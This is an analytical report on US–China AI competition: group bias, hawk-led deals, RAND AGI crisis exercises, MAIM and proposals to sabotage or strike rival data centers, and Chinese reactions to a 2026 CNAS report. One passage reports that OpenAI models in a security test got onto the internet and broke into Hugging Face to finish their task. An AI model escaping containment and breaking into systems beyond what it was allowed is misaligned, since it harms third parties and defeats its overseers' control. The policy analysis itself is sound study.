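One might hope that a roomful of officials would notice errors that a single person would miss. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments, using three biases that researchers had already linked to hawkish choices:

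- Reactive devaluation is thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it.
- Intentionality bias is assuming that someone caused harm on purpose.
- Risk seeking in the domain of losses is gambling to avoid a certain loss.

Groups showed these biases about as strongly as individuals did, whether one member had the final say or all decided together. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups might be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction. Real officials could be less biased than the experiment's participants because they have intelligence reports and years of shared experience, or more biased because they have careers to protect.

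All three biases could easily affect talks on AI. A Chinese official might accept Xue Lan's rule against unsupervised self-improvement but distrust the same rule if Washington proposed it. An American official who learned that a Chinese AI agent had broken into a US network might assume Beijing had ordered it. A government that thought it was about to lose the race for good might take risks it would refuse if it were ahead.

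### When a hawk proposes a deal

Hawks may push governments toward confrontation, but they may also be the people best able to end one. Voters know less than their leaders about whether a rival will keep a deal, so they look at who is recommending it. A hawk's recommendation gives them more reason to trust the rival than a dove's does, because a dove likes deals anyway and may recommend a bad one.

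An illustrative calculation shows the size this effect can reach. Let q be the chance, in voters' minds, that China would keep an agreement. Let a be the chance that a leader proposes one if China would keep it, and b the chance that the leader proposes one if China would not. By Bayes' rule, once the leader makes a proposal, voters should believe that China would keep the agreement with probability

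qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose that q is 0.5. A dove proposes 90 percent of the deals that would work and 60 percent of those that would not, while a hawk proposes 40 percent and 5 percent. A proposal from the dove raises voters' confidence that the deal would work only to 0.60, while one from the hawk raises it to 0.89. In the first example of the assurance game, restraint required a belief of at least 0.67, so voters would accept the hawk's deal and reject the dove's. But this hawk fails to propose 60 percent of the deals that would work.

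Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, built a fuller model in which two states that distrust each other have two periods to learn whether cooperation is possible. Neither knows at the start what the other wants. Schultz also argued that a hawk who tries diplomacy can gain votes by moving toward the political center, whereas a dove who does the same looks like an ideologue.

Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the idea on a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017. Participants read about a fictional President Richards facing very tense relations with China in 2027. The researchers randomly described Richards as a hawk or a dove and as a Republican or a Democrat. He either withdrew troops from the Arctic and canceled exercises there or made no changes.

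The gesture was unpopular whoever made it, raising disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and 12 for a hawk. Participants then learned how China had responded. If China took advantage of the United States, both kinds of president lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval and the dove still lost some. Participants were more confident that a hawk's gesture served the national interest than a dove's, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate.

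Randomization makes this experiment good evidence that a president's reputation affected the answers. It is weaker evidence of how voters would react to a real agreement, because opponents would attack the agreement for months and voters would have already made up their minds about the president. Mattes and Weeks (2019) also note in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* that earlier findings on the hawk's advantage were mixed.

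Trump fits the theory poorly. Schultz and two colleagues doubted in 2018 that he could count on a hawk's advantage in talks with North Korea. On AI, he has rejected restraint so often that his support for a limit might reassure Americans who fear losing the race. But he calls Xi a friend, so voters might see the same limit as a favor to Beijing. Bessent, who leads the talks and won the chip rule, may be able to vouch for a deal more convincingly than Trump.

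The rival also has to believe the offer, and a hawkish reputation can make that harder. In a May 2021 experiment, about 2,200 Americans read about a fictional Russian leader who closed one of seven Arctic bases. About 30 percent wanted the United States to close bases in return if the leader was a hawk, compared with about 46 percent if he was a dove. In a companion experiment that made Russia the stronger power in the Arctic, few people wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation hardly mattered. If Chinese officials think similarly, they may distrust an offer because it comes from an American hawk, and may be unwilling to accept limits from anyone while they feel behind.

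In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that the best type of leader for reaching a deal depends on whether voters can remove him. A democratic leader has to sell a deal at home, so it helps to be a hawk. An autocrat does not depend on voters, so what matters is whether he wants a deal, and doves want one more often. Goldfien finds this pairing of a hawkish democratic leader and a dovish autocrat at the end of the Cold War, with Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and in the peace between Israel and Egypt, with Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat. Sadat continued the peace process when several foreign ministers and other top aides resigned. Begin's hard line helped convince Israelis that giving up the Sinai was reasonable, and 75 percent of them supported the accords just before their parliament voted.

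Goldfien chose two successful cases, so they show how such a pairing can work but not how often it does. But if the theory is right, the views of Xi and the people he trusts matter at least as much as the choice between hawks and doves in Washington. A hawk's endorsement would probably not persuade Chinese officials who could block a deal, because they have their own information about the United States and do not need to infer it from who is speaking.

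### Nixon in Beijing and Baruch at the United Nations

The hawk's advantage is popularly known by the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Richard Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, and in February 1972 he flew to Beijing to meet Mao Zedong. A few conservatives rebelled, including Representative John Ashbrook of Ohio, who ran against him in that year's Republican primaries but never came close to winning. Mao understood the advantage too. Goldfien recounts that Mao told Nixon he "preferred rightists" because they could do what people on the left only talked about.

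Nixon's reputation only partly explains his success. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, so both Mao and Nixon had a strong reason to want help against Moscow. Mao was a hawk by most standards, which suggests that a common enemy can bring two hawks together. The communiqué that ended the visit also let each government state its own position where they disagreed, and neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Carter, a more dovish president, established full diplomatic relations in 1979.

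Bernard Baruch's case shows that credibility at home may not be enough. In 1946 Truman chose Baruch, a financier whom senators respected, to present an American plan for the international control of atomic energy. Officials led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, had already drafted one. They wanted an international agency to own or manage uranium mines and the most dangerous plants, so that if a country seized them, the others would have warning.

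Baruch thought the draft lacked enforcement. He wanted "an international law with teeth in it", and in June 1946 he told the United Nations that punishment for violators must be certain and that no country should be able to veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working.

The US government saw this as a sensible precaution against cheating, but to the Soviet government it meant opening the country to outsiders while the Americans still had the only atomic bombs, and giving up its veto in a Security Council where most members sided with the United States. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons. Neither government would accept the greater risk during the transition. The UN commission approved the American plan in December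 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's terms made it easier for Moscow to refuse, but they may not have changed the outcome. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, well before Baruch spoke, and would probably have disliked the Acheson–Lilienthal version too. Truman also supported the tougher terms, so they were not Baruch's policy alone. Still, because the United States insisted on them, it never found out whether Stalin would have accepted milder ones.

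An agreement to limit advanced AI would resemble Baruch's problem more than Nixon's. Nixon and Mao could improve relations without trusting each other much. A government that stops training its most powerful models has to worry about what the other is doing in the meantime. Whether each government accepts a deal could depend on the order in which the two sides open their data centers to inspection or give up advantages. A hawk can assure Americans that a deal is safe, but China will reject a deal that wins their approval by making China take all the early risks.

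### RAND's Two Moonshots exercises

Neither case involved a technology that might give one country a permanent lead or escape everyone's control. RAND has been running exercises to see how officials might reason about such a technology, in which participants advise an American president in a crisis over AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots.

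The crisis begins when US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support. A facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Participants assess what the news means for US security, debate their staffs' options and recommend a course to the president.

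Participants' recommendations depended heavily on two beliefs, one of which was about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The more seriously they took this possibility, the more willing they were to consider steps that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

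The other belief was about safety. People who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up their own country's. Those who stressed the dangers of the technology were open to an entente, or understanding, with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its lead. These two concerns are close to the two quantities in RAND's formal model of the race, the value of winning and the harm from unsafe development. The exercises suggest that people weigh the same things without using a formal model.

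Participants also recognized how limited their knowledge was. They had to judge whether a 12-month Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company had really built AGI, which they did not all define the same way. Many of their proposals were the same regardless of their views on China. They wanted the government to understand advanced AI better and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving labs access to sensitive or even classified data.

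Role-play is good at bringing out this kind of reasoning, including assumptions officials might not put in a memo. It can also reveal practical gaps, such as the lack of a quick way to check a company's claim. But it cannot predict what a real administration would do, because the participants faced no voters and no consequences. Six runs are also too few to show how common each response would be, and starting the scenario with a Chinese crash program may have encouraged participants to think in terms of a race.

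The exercises do not show whether beliefs about AGI, such as that it will bring lasting dominance, turn people into hawks or whether hawks find those beliefs easy to accept. RAND could test this by giving groups different intelligence about the size of the advantage or the danger and comparing their recommendations. The test would also need people playing the Chinese leadership, because a response that looks prudent to American officials may look to Chinese leaders like preparation for an attack.

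## Proposals to sabotage or strike a rival's AI infrastructure

The main public proposals for attacking a rival's AI projects come from Americans outside government. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which introduced the concept of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. All three predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, and they want governments to turn the threat of sabotage into stable deterrence.

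In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former Obama White House national security staffer now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, asked the US government to plan ways to stop China from building AGI. The options he discusses go as far as missile strikes. Planning an attack is different from advocating one, but leaders in a crisis may find it easier to choose an option that has already been planned.

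No serving official in Washington or Beijing appears to have publicly endorsed such attacks. In early 2026, Mazarr wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, that neither side seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual. Military planners may have gone further than their leaders. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that cyber commands need little justification to develop attacks on a rival's data centers, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is already their job.

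### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM starts from the fear that one country could use superintelligence to dominate all the others. A country with the only superhuman AI scientists might quickly invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not rely on its promises of peaceful use, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors conclude that a government would try to disable a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished.

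*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that sabotaging a rival's AI projects is feasible because advanced AI depends on huge data centers that are hard to put underground, labs with weak security and a fragile supply of chips. The paper contends that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the AI superpowers' situation, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by the same authors, imagines Washington threatening cyberattacks on Beijing's data centers as China nears superintelligence. The essay predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would do much the same if the United States were ahead.

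Hendrycks and his coauthors also recommend that governments make this situation more stable by establishing an escalation ladder, an ordered set of responses that starts with espionage, moves on to covert interference with AI training and to cyberattacks, and ends with physical attacks on data centers. A government could then show alarm with a small step and give its rival time to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja name one activity that would clearly justify sabotage, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help.

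The proposed safeguards include talks to clarify such red lines, AI-assisted inspections of data centers and ways to verify where chips are. Governments would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival concluded they were preparing to rush to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence will hold for some years, until governments can replace it with something easier to verify.

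The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which a superpower that attacked first would suffer devastating retaliation. But nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, whereas under MAIM each country threatens to act first. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic that kept the nuclear peace. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and say MAIM is more like American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

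### What Stokes recommended and what the headlines said

Stokes's CNAS report, *Superpowers and AGI*, came out on August 27, 2026. In it, he considers what would happen to the rivalry between the United States and China if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting whether it will arrive. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. He also thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

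None of the report's nine recommendations is to attack China. The closest is to run an exercise exploring when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI, which might resemble the role-playing exercises that Predd and colleagues ran at RAND. Stokes also wants the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The report also recommends creating diplomatic channels with China and with American allies, and putting AGI on the agenda. Other recommendations cover tracking the most advanced AI systems, keeping American technology out of Chinese projects and cushioning AGI's effects on society.

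The body of the report goes further than this list. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes passages discussing sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and suggesting that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes calls missile and bomb attacks the last and most dangerous option. He includes preventive strikes before China has AGI, and says American agencies would have to consider the risk of a general war.

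At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. This goes further than proposing a role-playing exercise, because agencies would start working on the grounds for an attack, but it does not call for the United States to carry one out.

Some coverage missed this difference. Wilkins (2026) kept the word "consider" in the headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but TechRadar's headline began with an instruction to bomb. TechRadar's article also claimed that the report treats AGI as inevitable, which the report's introduction contradicts, and that the United States should "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems". Only the part about the leading state comes from Stokes, whose wording suggests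 that he was describing the options of whichever country had fallen behind. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), presented the contingency as a proposal. In China, Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers* treated the report as a possible preview of American policy.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, warned that preventive strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers over how China might use its data centers in the future.

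### Would a threat of sabotage stop anyone?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), breaks MAIM into three claims. It takes the case in which the United States is ahead and China might attack, and gives each claim a rough probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

1. China expects that if the United States alone has superintelligence, the Communist Party will fall or China will stop being a great power (about 70 percent).
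2. China attacks, and delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM works as its supporters expect. That chance falls to 15 percent if each probability is ten points lower and rises to 39 percent if each is ten points higher.

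Delaney's figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. This need not mean war, since American developers might carry on in better-protected data centers, but it is a large risk for a policy meant to bring stability.

The argument for the first claim is that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do most AI research. Delaney counters that governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an early superintelligence might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. China might also expect to keep up by stealing American models, and so have no need to attack.

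The second claim depends partly on whether Washington could promise not to abuse its power. Delaney thinks such a promise would be hard to make binding, because a country that dominated the world would no longer face pressure to keep it. The United States could give its AI models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without that rule, but it may be unwilling to accept such a strict limit. As for the third claim, most Americans probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but hawks could portray a retreat as weakness.

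Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a different objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Threatening to destroy a country's AI project gives that country little reason to abandon it, because the country would lose the project either way.

Some simple algebra shows how much force this objection has. Let V be the value of completing the project, q the chance that a rival destroys it first, and D any further damage from the attack. If stopping is worth nothing, the threat deters only when

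qD > (1 − q)V.

Suppose that V is 10 and q is 0.5. The further damage then has to be greater than 10, as large as the prize itself. If stopping instead brings an agreement worth R, the condition becomes

qD > (1 − q)V − R.

With an R of 4, damage of just over 2 is enough. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that threats of sabotage would work far better with an offer than alone, as long as the rival still believed the offer.

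Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if a rival keeps going. They argue that the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal belligerent intentions. The first point is sound, but the second is doubtful because a country that only feared an attack would also protect its data centers.

### Seeing a breakthrough in time

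A government planning to sabotage a dangerous AI project would need to know when the project had become dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja are optimistic that it could, arguing that well-resourced states can get information out of most labs and that an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence in most projections. David Abecassis, one of their critics, argues that it could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond.

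Mazarr expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so nobody could point to a threshold that justified a war. Stokes also allows that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. Delaney adds that the leading country could enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single increase provoked an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not require exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat by taking down the power grid. But a vague limit on research inside a lab is much harder to respect or enforce, because everyone can see a blackout, while the two governments may disagree about whether anyone has crossed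 the research limit.

Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so Chinese leaders could misjudge even accurate reports about American labs. If Barath Harithas is right that the United States could discover major Chinese advances a year or two late, American sabotage might come after the breakthrough it was meant to prevent.

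False alarms would be common even with fairly good intelligence. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence. Its adversary's spies would raise the alarm in 80 percent of cases where it was close, and in 20 percent of cases where it was not. When the alarm came, the chance that it was correct would be

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.31.

A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that posed no immediate threat, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues therefore fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

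### How much time an attack would buy

Destroying AI chips would probably delay a determined country's development of superintelligence by roughly one to five years, according to a quantitative model of such attacks. The model sets the computing power needed for superintelligence and projects how quickly the country's chip supply and software efficiency will grow. It then removes some of the chips and compares when the country would reach superintelligence with and without the loss.

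Destroying even 90 percent of a country's existing AI computing power has little effect in this model. Each year's new chips add more capacity than the previous year's, so the country soon makes up the loss. Stopping chip production has a peak effect nearly ten times as large, but only if it happens early, when governments would have the least evidence that an attack was necessary. By the final year before superintelligence, most of the necessary chips are already in place, and none of the modeled attacks gains more than three years.

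The government of the country under attack could also adapt by giving nine-tenths of the surviving computing power to the country's leading lab. This would nearly cancel the effect of a large attack on both data centers and chip production. After a smaller attack, the lab could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

The model relies on uncertain forecasts and assumes that the attacked country keeps building at full speed. Investors and insurers might refuse to back new data centers that a foreign government had shown it would bomb, which would lengthen the delay. The model also leaves out cyberattacks, the form of sabotage governments would be most likely to try. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much cyberattacks would slow a rival.

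A delay of a few years may be long enough for MAIM's purposes, since Hendrycks and Khoja want only to hold off superintelligence until better arrangements exist. But an attack would leave neither government in a good position to use that time to work on safety or negotiate inspections. A country that had just lost its data centers would probably move its research to protected military sites and look for ways to defeat the attacker.

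### Retaliation, and the comparison with Iran

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The model of chip losses includes several dozen targets, but striking them would still be an enormous attack on a nuclear power. Delaney points out that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. AI data centers are also closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces, so its leaders might mistake a limited strike for the start of a larger attack.

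Cyberattacks are more plausible because both governments are used to them. In Root's model of a single round of the US–China race, both sides choose sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. But such attacks may lose their effect, because defenders can fix the flaws they find and, after a few incidents, might disconnect their most important systems from outside networks. The attacking government would then have to escalate or give up.

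Uncertainty about who was responsible could make this worse. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM works even if the saboteur is never identified, because a developer who fears sabotage will slow down regardless of who is behind it. That may be true of the developer, but its government could still retaliate against the wrong country, particularly in a crisis when it already expected an attack.

The comparison with Iran shows that states will use force against a technology they fear, but not that they would do so against China. After Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, Zoran (2024) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some Israelis wanted a powerful and immediate response, while others feared a regional war. The options included covert operations like those Israel had carried out before. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran could retaliate with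 missiles but, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

Nuclear programs are also easier to identify and measure than AI programs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, and the plants that make these materials have few other uses. Much AI progress comes from better methods, which can survive the loss of any building. The same data center may also serve a weapons lab, a bank and a hospital.

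### How exposed the United States is

American proposals usually target Chinese data centers, but the same reasoning would also allow China to attack American ones. The United States may have more to lose, since it has several times as much computing power.

China already has some of the access it would need for sabotage. In February 2024, US security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war, not collecting secrets. Beijing denies the charge. Data centers need electricity and water, so an attacker could interrupt AI work without breaking into a lab.

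CSIS's *Red Kraken* calls China the world's most prolific state hacker. On July 21, 2026, the think tank ran a cyber defense exercise with members of two House committees. The exercise was partly a response to an accident earlier that month, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to complete their task. AI may make sabotage easier, and a government under attack may find it harder to tell a foreign operation from a runaway model.

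*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that if a national project relies on existing supply chains, the equipment in its American data centers could contain hidden Chinese means of surveillance or sabotage, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. The warning does not by itself show that suppliers have compromised any equipment.

The factories that make and package the most advanced AI chips are largely in Taiwan, which China claims. A blockade or invasion could cut off the main American supply without an attack on the United States. China would be hurt too, because its companies still depend heavily on Nvidia chips made there. A blockade might also frighten the US government into giving the leading American lab most of the country's computing power, which would be counterproductive if Beijing had hoped to slow American AI. Delaney thinks attacks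 on data centers in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, setting a precedent for attacks on commercial data centers. TechRadar reported, without giving details, that the strikes knocked some American military capabilities offline. The attacks make it harder to believe that a government at war would spare a data center because a private company owned it. They are much weaker evidence for MAIM, because Iran was already fighting, hit buildings in smaller neighboring countries, and was not trying to keep the United States from reaching superintelligence.

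### Resilience as an alternative

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favor making attacks less useful over threatening them. They want the United States to make its AI infrastructure more resilient and to develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces. The RAND paper draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterward. It is not designed to win the race or slow it.

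Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. He admits there is too little trust for these promises to solve the problem, so his plan relies more on dispersing and protecting data centers, adding spare capacity, watching foreign AI programs closely and not falling decisively behind. He also wants stronger cybersecurity and disaster recovery across society, because he expects a series of smaller AI-enabled attacks and accidents to be a greater danger than a sudden shift in power.

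Hendrycks and Khoja regard a heavily protected race as the most dangerous outcome. Under MAIM, each country feels safer because it could stop the other, so protecting data centers removes the source of stability. Chinese officials could not easily tell whether American data centers were dispersed and fortified to survive an attack or to let Washington race without interference, so the defenses themselves would be subject to Jervis's security dilemma. Protecting data centers would also do little to stop a country from building a system it could not control.

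Which approach looks better depends partly on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. If it comes gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, governments will have time to adjust and little reason to risk attacking a rival. He concedes that a single profound threshold could change this, because one country might then face strategic defeat.

Delaney points out that what governments would need to build depends on which approach they prefer. Supporters of MAIM should want data centers far from cities and critical infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. They should also accept security weak enough for rivals to see inside, though this might let terrorists steal a dangerous model, which they want to prevent. People who prefer that the United States race ahead should want hardened sites and a credible threat of severe retaliation. Delaney recommends research on verification in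 either case, because it would let both governments enforce a pause or other limits if they decided these were needed.

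## What threats of attack do to negotiation

Most people who want to threaten a rival's AI projects also want to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja, for example, see Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as a way to hold off superintelligence until governments have something easier to verify. Their plan therefore depends on how the threat affects the chances of an agreement.

One view is that threats push rivals to negotiate. A government that expects to win the race has little reason to accept limits. If it believes its rival will wreck its project before it wins, racing becomes less appealing and a deal more appealing, whether or not the two governments like each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They think careful deterrence could discourage racing, and they combine it with cooperation. But they also count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, especially if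 the leading country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others.

Critics of such threats expect them to make an agreement harder to reach. Hardliners in Beijing already treat American chip controls as proof of hostile intent, and threats of missile strikes give them a stronger argument against colleagues who favor limits on AI. The threats also give China a reason to hide its data centers, which an agreement would probably require it to open to inspection.

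### Inspectors and attackers want the same information

American inspectors checking that China had stopped training its largest models would want to know where the chips are, how much power each site uses and what is running there. A military planner choosing targets would want the same information. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists, argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem prevents many agreements, since monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to make a country easier to attack.

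Governments have abused inspections before. In January 1999, a few weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

The assurance game shows how little suspicion it takes to spoil an inspection scheme. In the earlier example, early detection of cheating cut the trust threshold from 0.67 to 0.33 by raising S, the payoff to a government that holds back while its rival races, from 0 to 1.5. Suppose now that a government that holds back must also open its sites. Let e be the expected cost of an attack that uses what the inspectors learn. This cost comes off both R and S, so the threshold becomes

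p\* = (0.5 + e) / 1.5.

When e reaches 0.5, the threshold returns to 0.67 and the inspections have achieved nothing. If an attack would cause a loss of 5 on the same illustrative scale, a 10 percent chance of one is enough to bring e to 0.5. MAIM's supporters want both inspections and threats of strikes, but a government that threatens strikes while asking for inspections undermines its request.

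The problem is less severe for large data centers that satellites can already find, because a missile planner would learn little more about them from inspections. But inspections could help a hacker learn a lot about the equipment inside, and they might reveal smaller sites that nobody had noticed.

### How China reacted to the CNAS report

Jacob Stokes's CNAS report, which discussed strikes on Chinese data centers without recommending them, came out on August 27, 2026. Chinese media began covering it a week later, after Stokes spoke about it at an online event.

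Global Times, a state newspaper, responded with an unsigned commentary that called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper spent much of the commentary trying to show that CNAS is close to the US government. Kurt Campbell, who helped found the think tank in 2007, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, where Stokes had also worked. Global Times warned that such ideas could pass through the "revolving door" into official policy. It also accused mainstream American media of feeding war fever by largely ignoring the report.

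One piece of the commentary's evidence seems to depend on how one word was translated. Stokes said the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and the commentary took this as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Chinese outlets had translated "implications" as *yingxiang*, which can also mean "influence". In the original English, Stokes was only describing how analysts work out what a technology means for governments.

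The personal links are real, but Stokes worked for Barack Obama and Campbell for Joe Biden, so neither link shows what Trump's officials think. The argument about the revolving door is harder to dismiss, because a long agreement would outlast Trump's presidency.

Chinese coverage varied more than the Global Times commentary suggests. On September 4 the news site Guancha called the idea reckless and said that some American politicians and think-tank figures were militarizing technology. But it also said that a think-tank report is not a US government decision, and complained mainly that such talk poisons the atmosphere.

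The next day, the video outlet Kankan News carried comments from Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute, who objected to comparing AGI to nuclear weapons. He argued that a nuclear bomb is a weapon, but AGI will be a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet. This objection would apply to arms control as well as to air strikes, because if AGI is a foundation for the whole economy, a limit on it looks to Beijing like a limit on China's development.

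The harshest response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of Global Times, who posted it on the social media site Weibo on the evening of September 4, according to UDN. Hu wanted China to treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and to retaliate first against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, then against targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, ahead of the Pentagon's forecast of 2030, and invited a Chinese think tank to publish a matching proposal. He cited US military action in Venezuela as evidence that Washington uses force for economic ends.

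Hu's post is the best example of a threat strengthening hardliners' arguments, but it is limited evidence. Hu is retired and said he was writing as a private citizen. He also acknowledged he had called for a larger arsenal many times before, so the CNAS report prompted him to repeat his view but did not change it. His reasoning is close to that of MAIM's supporters, since he thinks war becomes less likely the more firmly China prepares to retaliate. He added that officials in neither country talk publicly about such a showdown.

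China's foreign ministry does not appear to have commented on the report, but it has complained about American preparations for cyberattacks. When a reporter asked in March 2026 about Pentagon talks with AI companies on automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids, spokeswoman Mao Ning called the United States the main source of instability in cyberspace (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

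On August 27, the day CNAS published its report, another spokesman, Lin Jian, accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into the center that keeps China's official time. According to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*, he said Washington was placing tools in Chinese infrastructure for possible large-scale attacks. Lin was answering American accusations of Chinese hacking, so he had a reason to accuse Washington in return. In the same remarks, he asked for cybersecurity dialogue between equals.

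Some Chinese specialists had already encountered the idea of sabotage without any outcry. In June, Tsinghua University's center for security studies (CISS, 2026) summarized Philip Root's RAND paper, in which both countries choose sabotage. The summary was neutral and stressed Root's more hopeful finding about shared risks. RAND's abstract model evidently caused less offense than a former White House official discussing missiles, although far fewer people would have read the paper.

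### The agreement three weeks later

On September 24, three weeks after Stokes's event, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The angry coverage had not stopped Beijing from negotiating, but the talk of strikes cannot have been what persuaded it to negotiate. Five weeks before the CNAS report appeared, AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reported that the two governments were already planning AI talks for September.

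Preparations for AI talks continued while Chinese commentators were attacking Stokes. On September 5, The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) described plans for a meeting in Beijing. Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested that labs in both countries police themselves and share information. The two sides instead discussed AI at a trade meeting in New York, but no public evidence links that change to CNAS.

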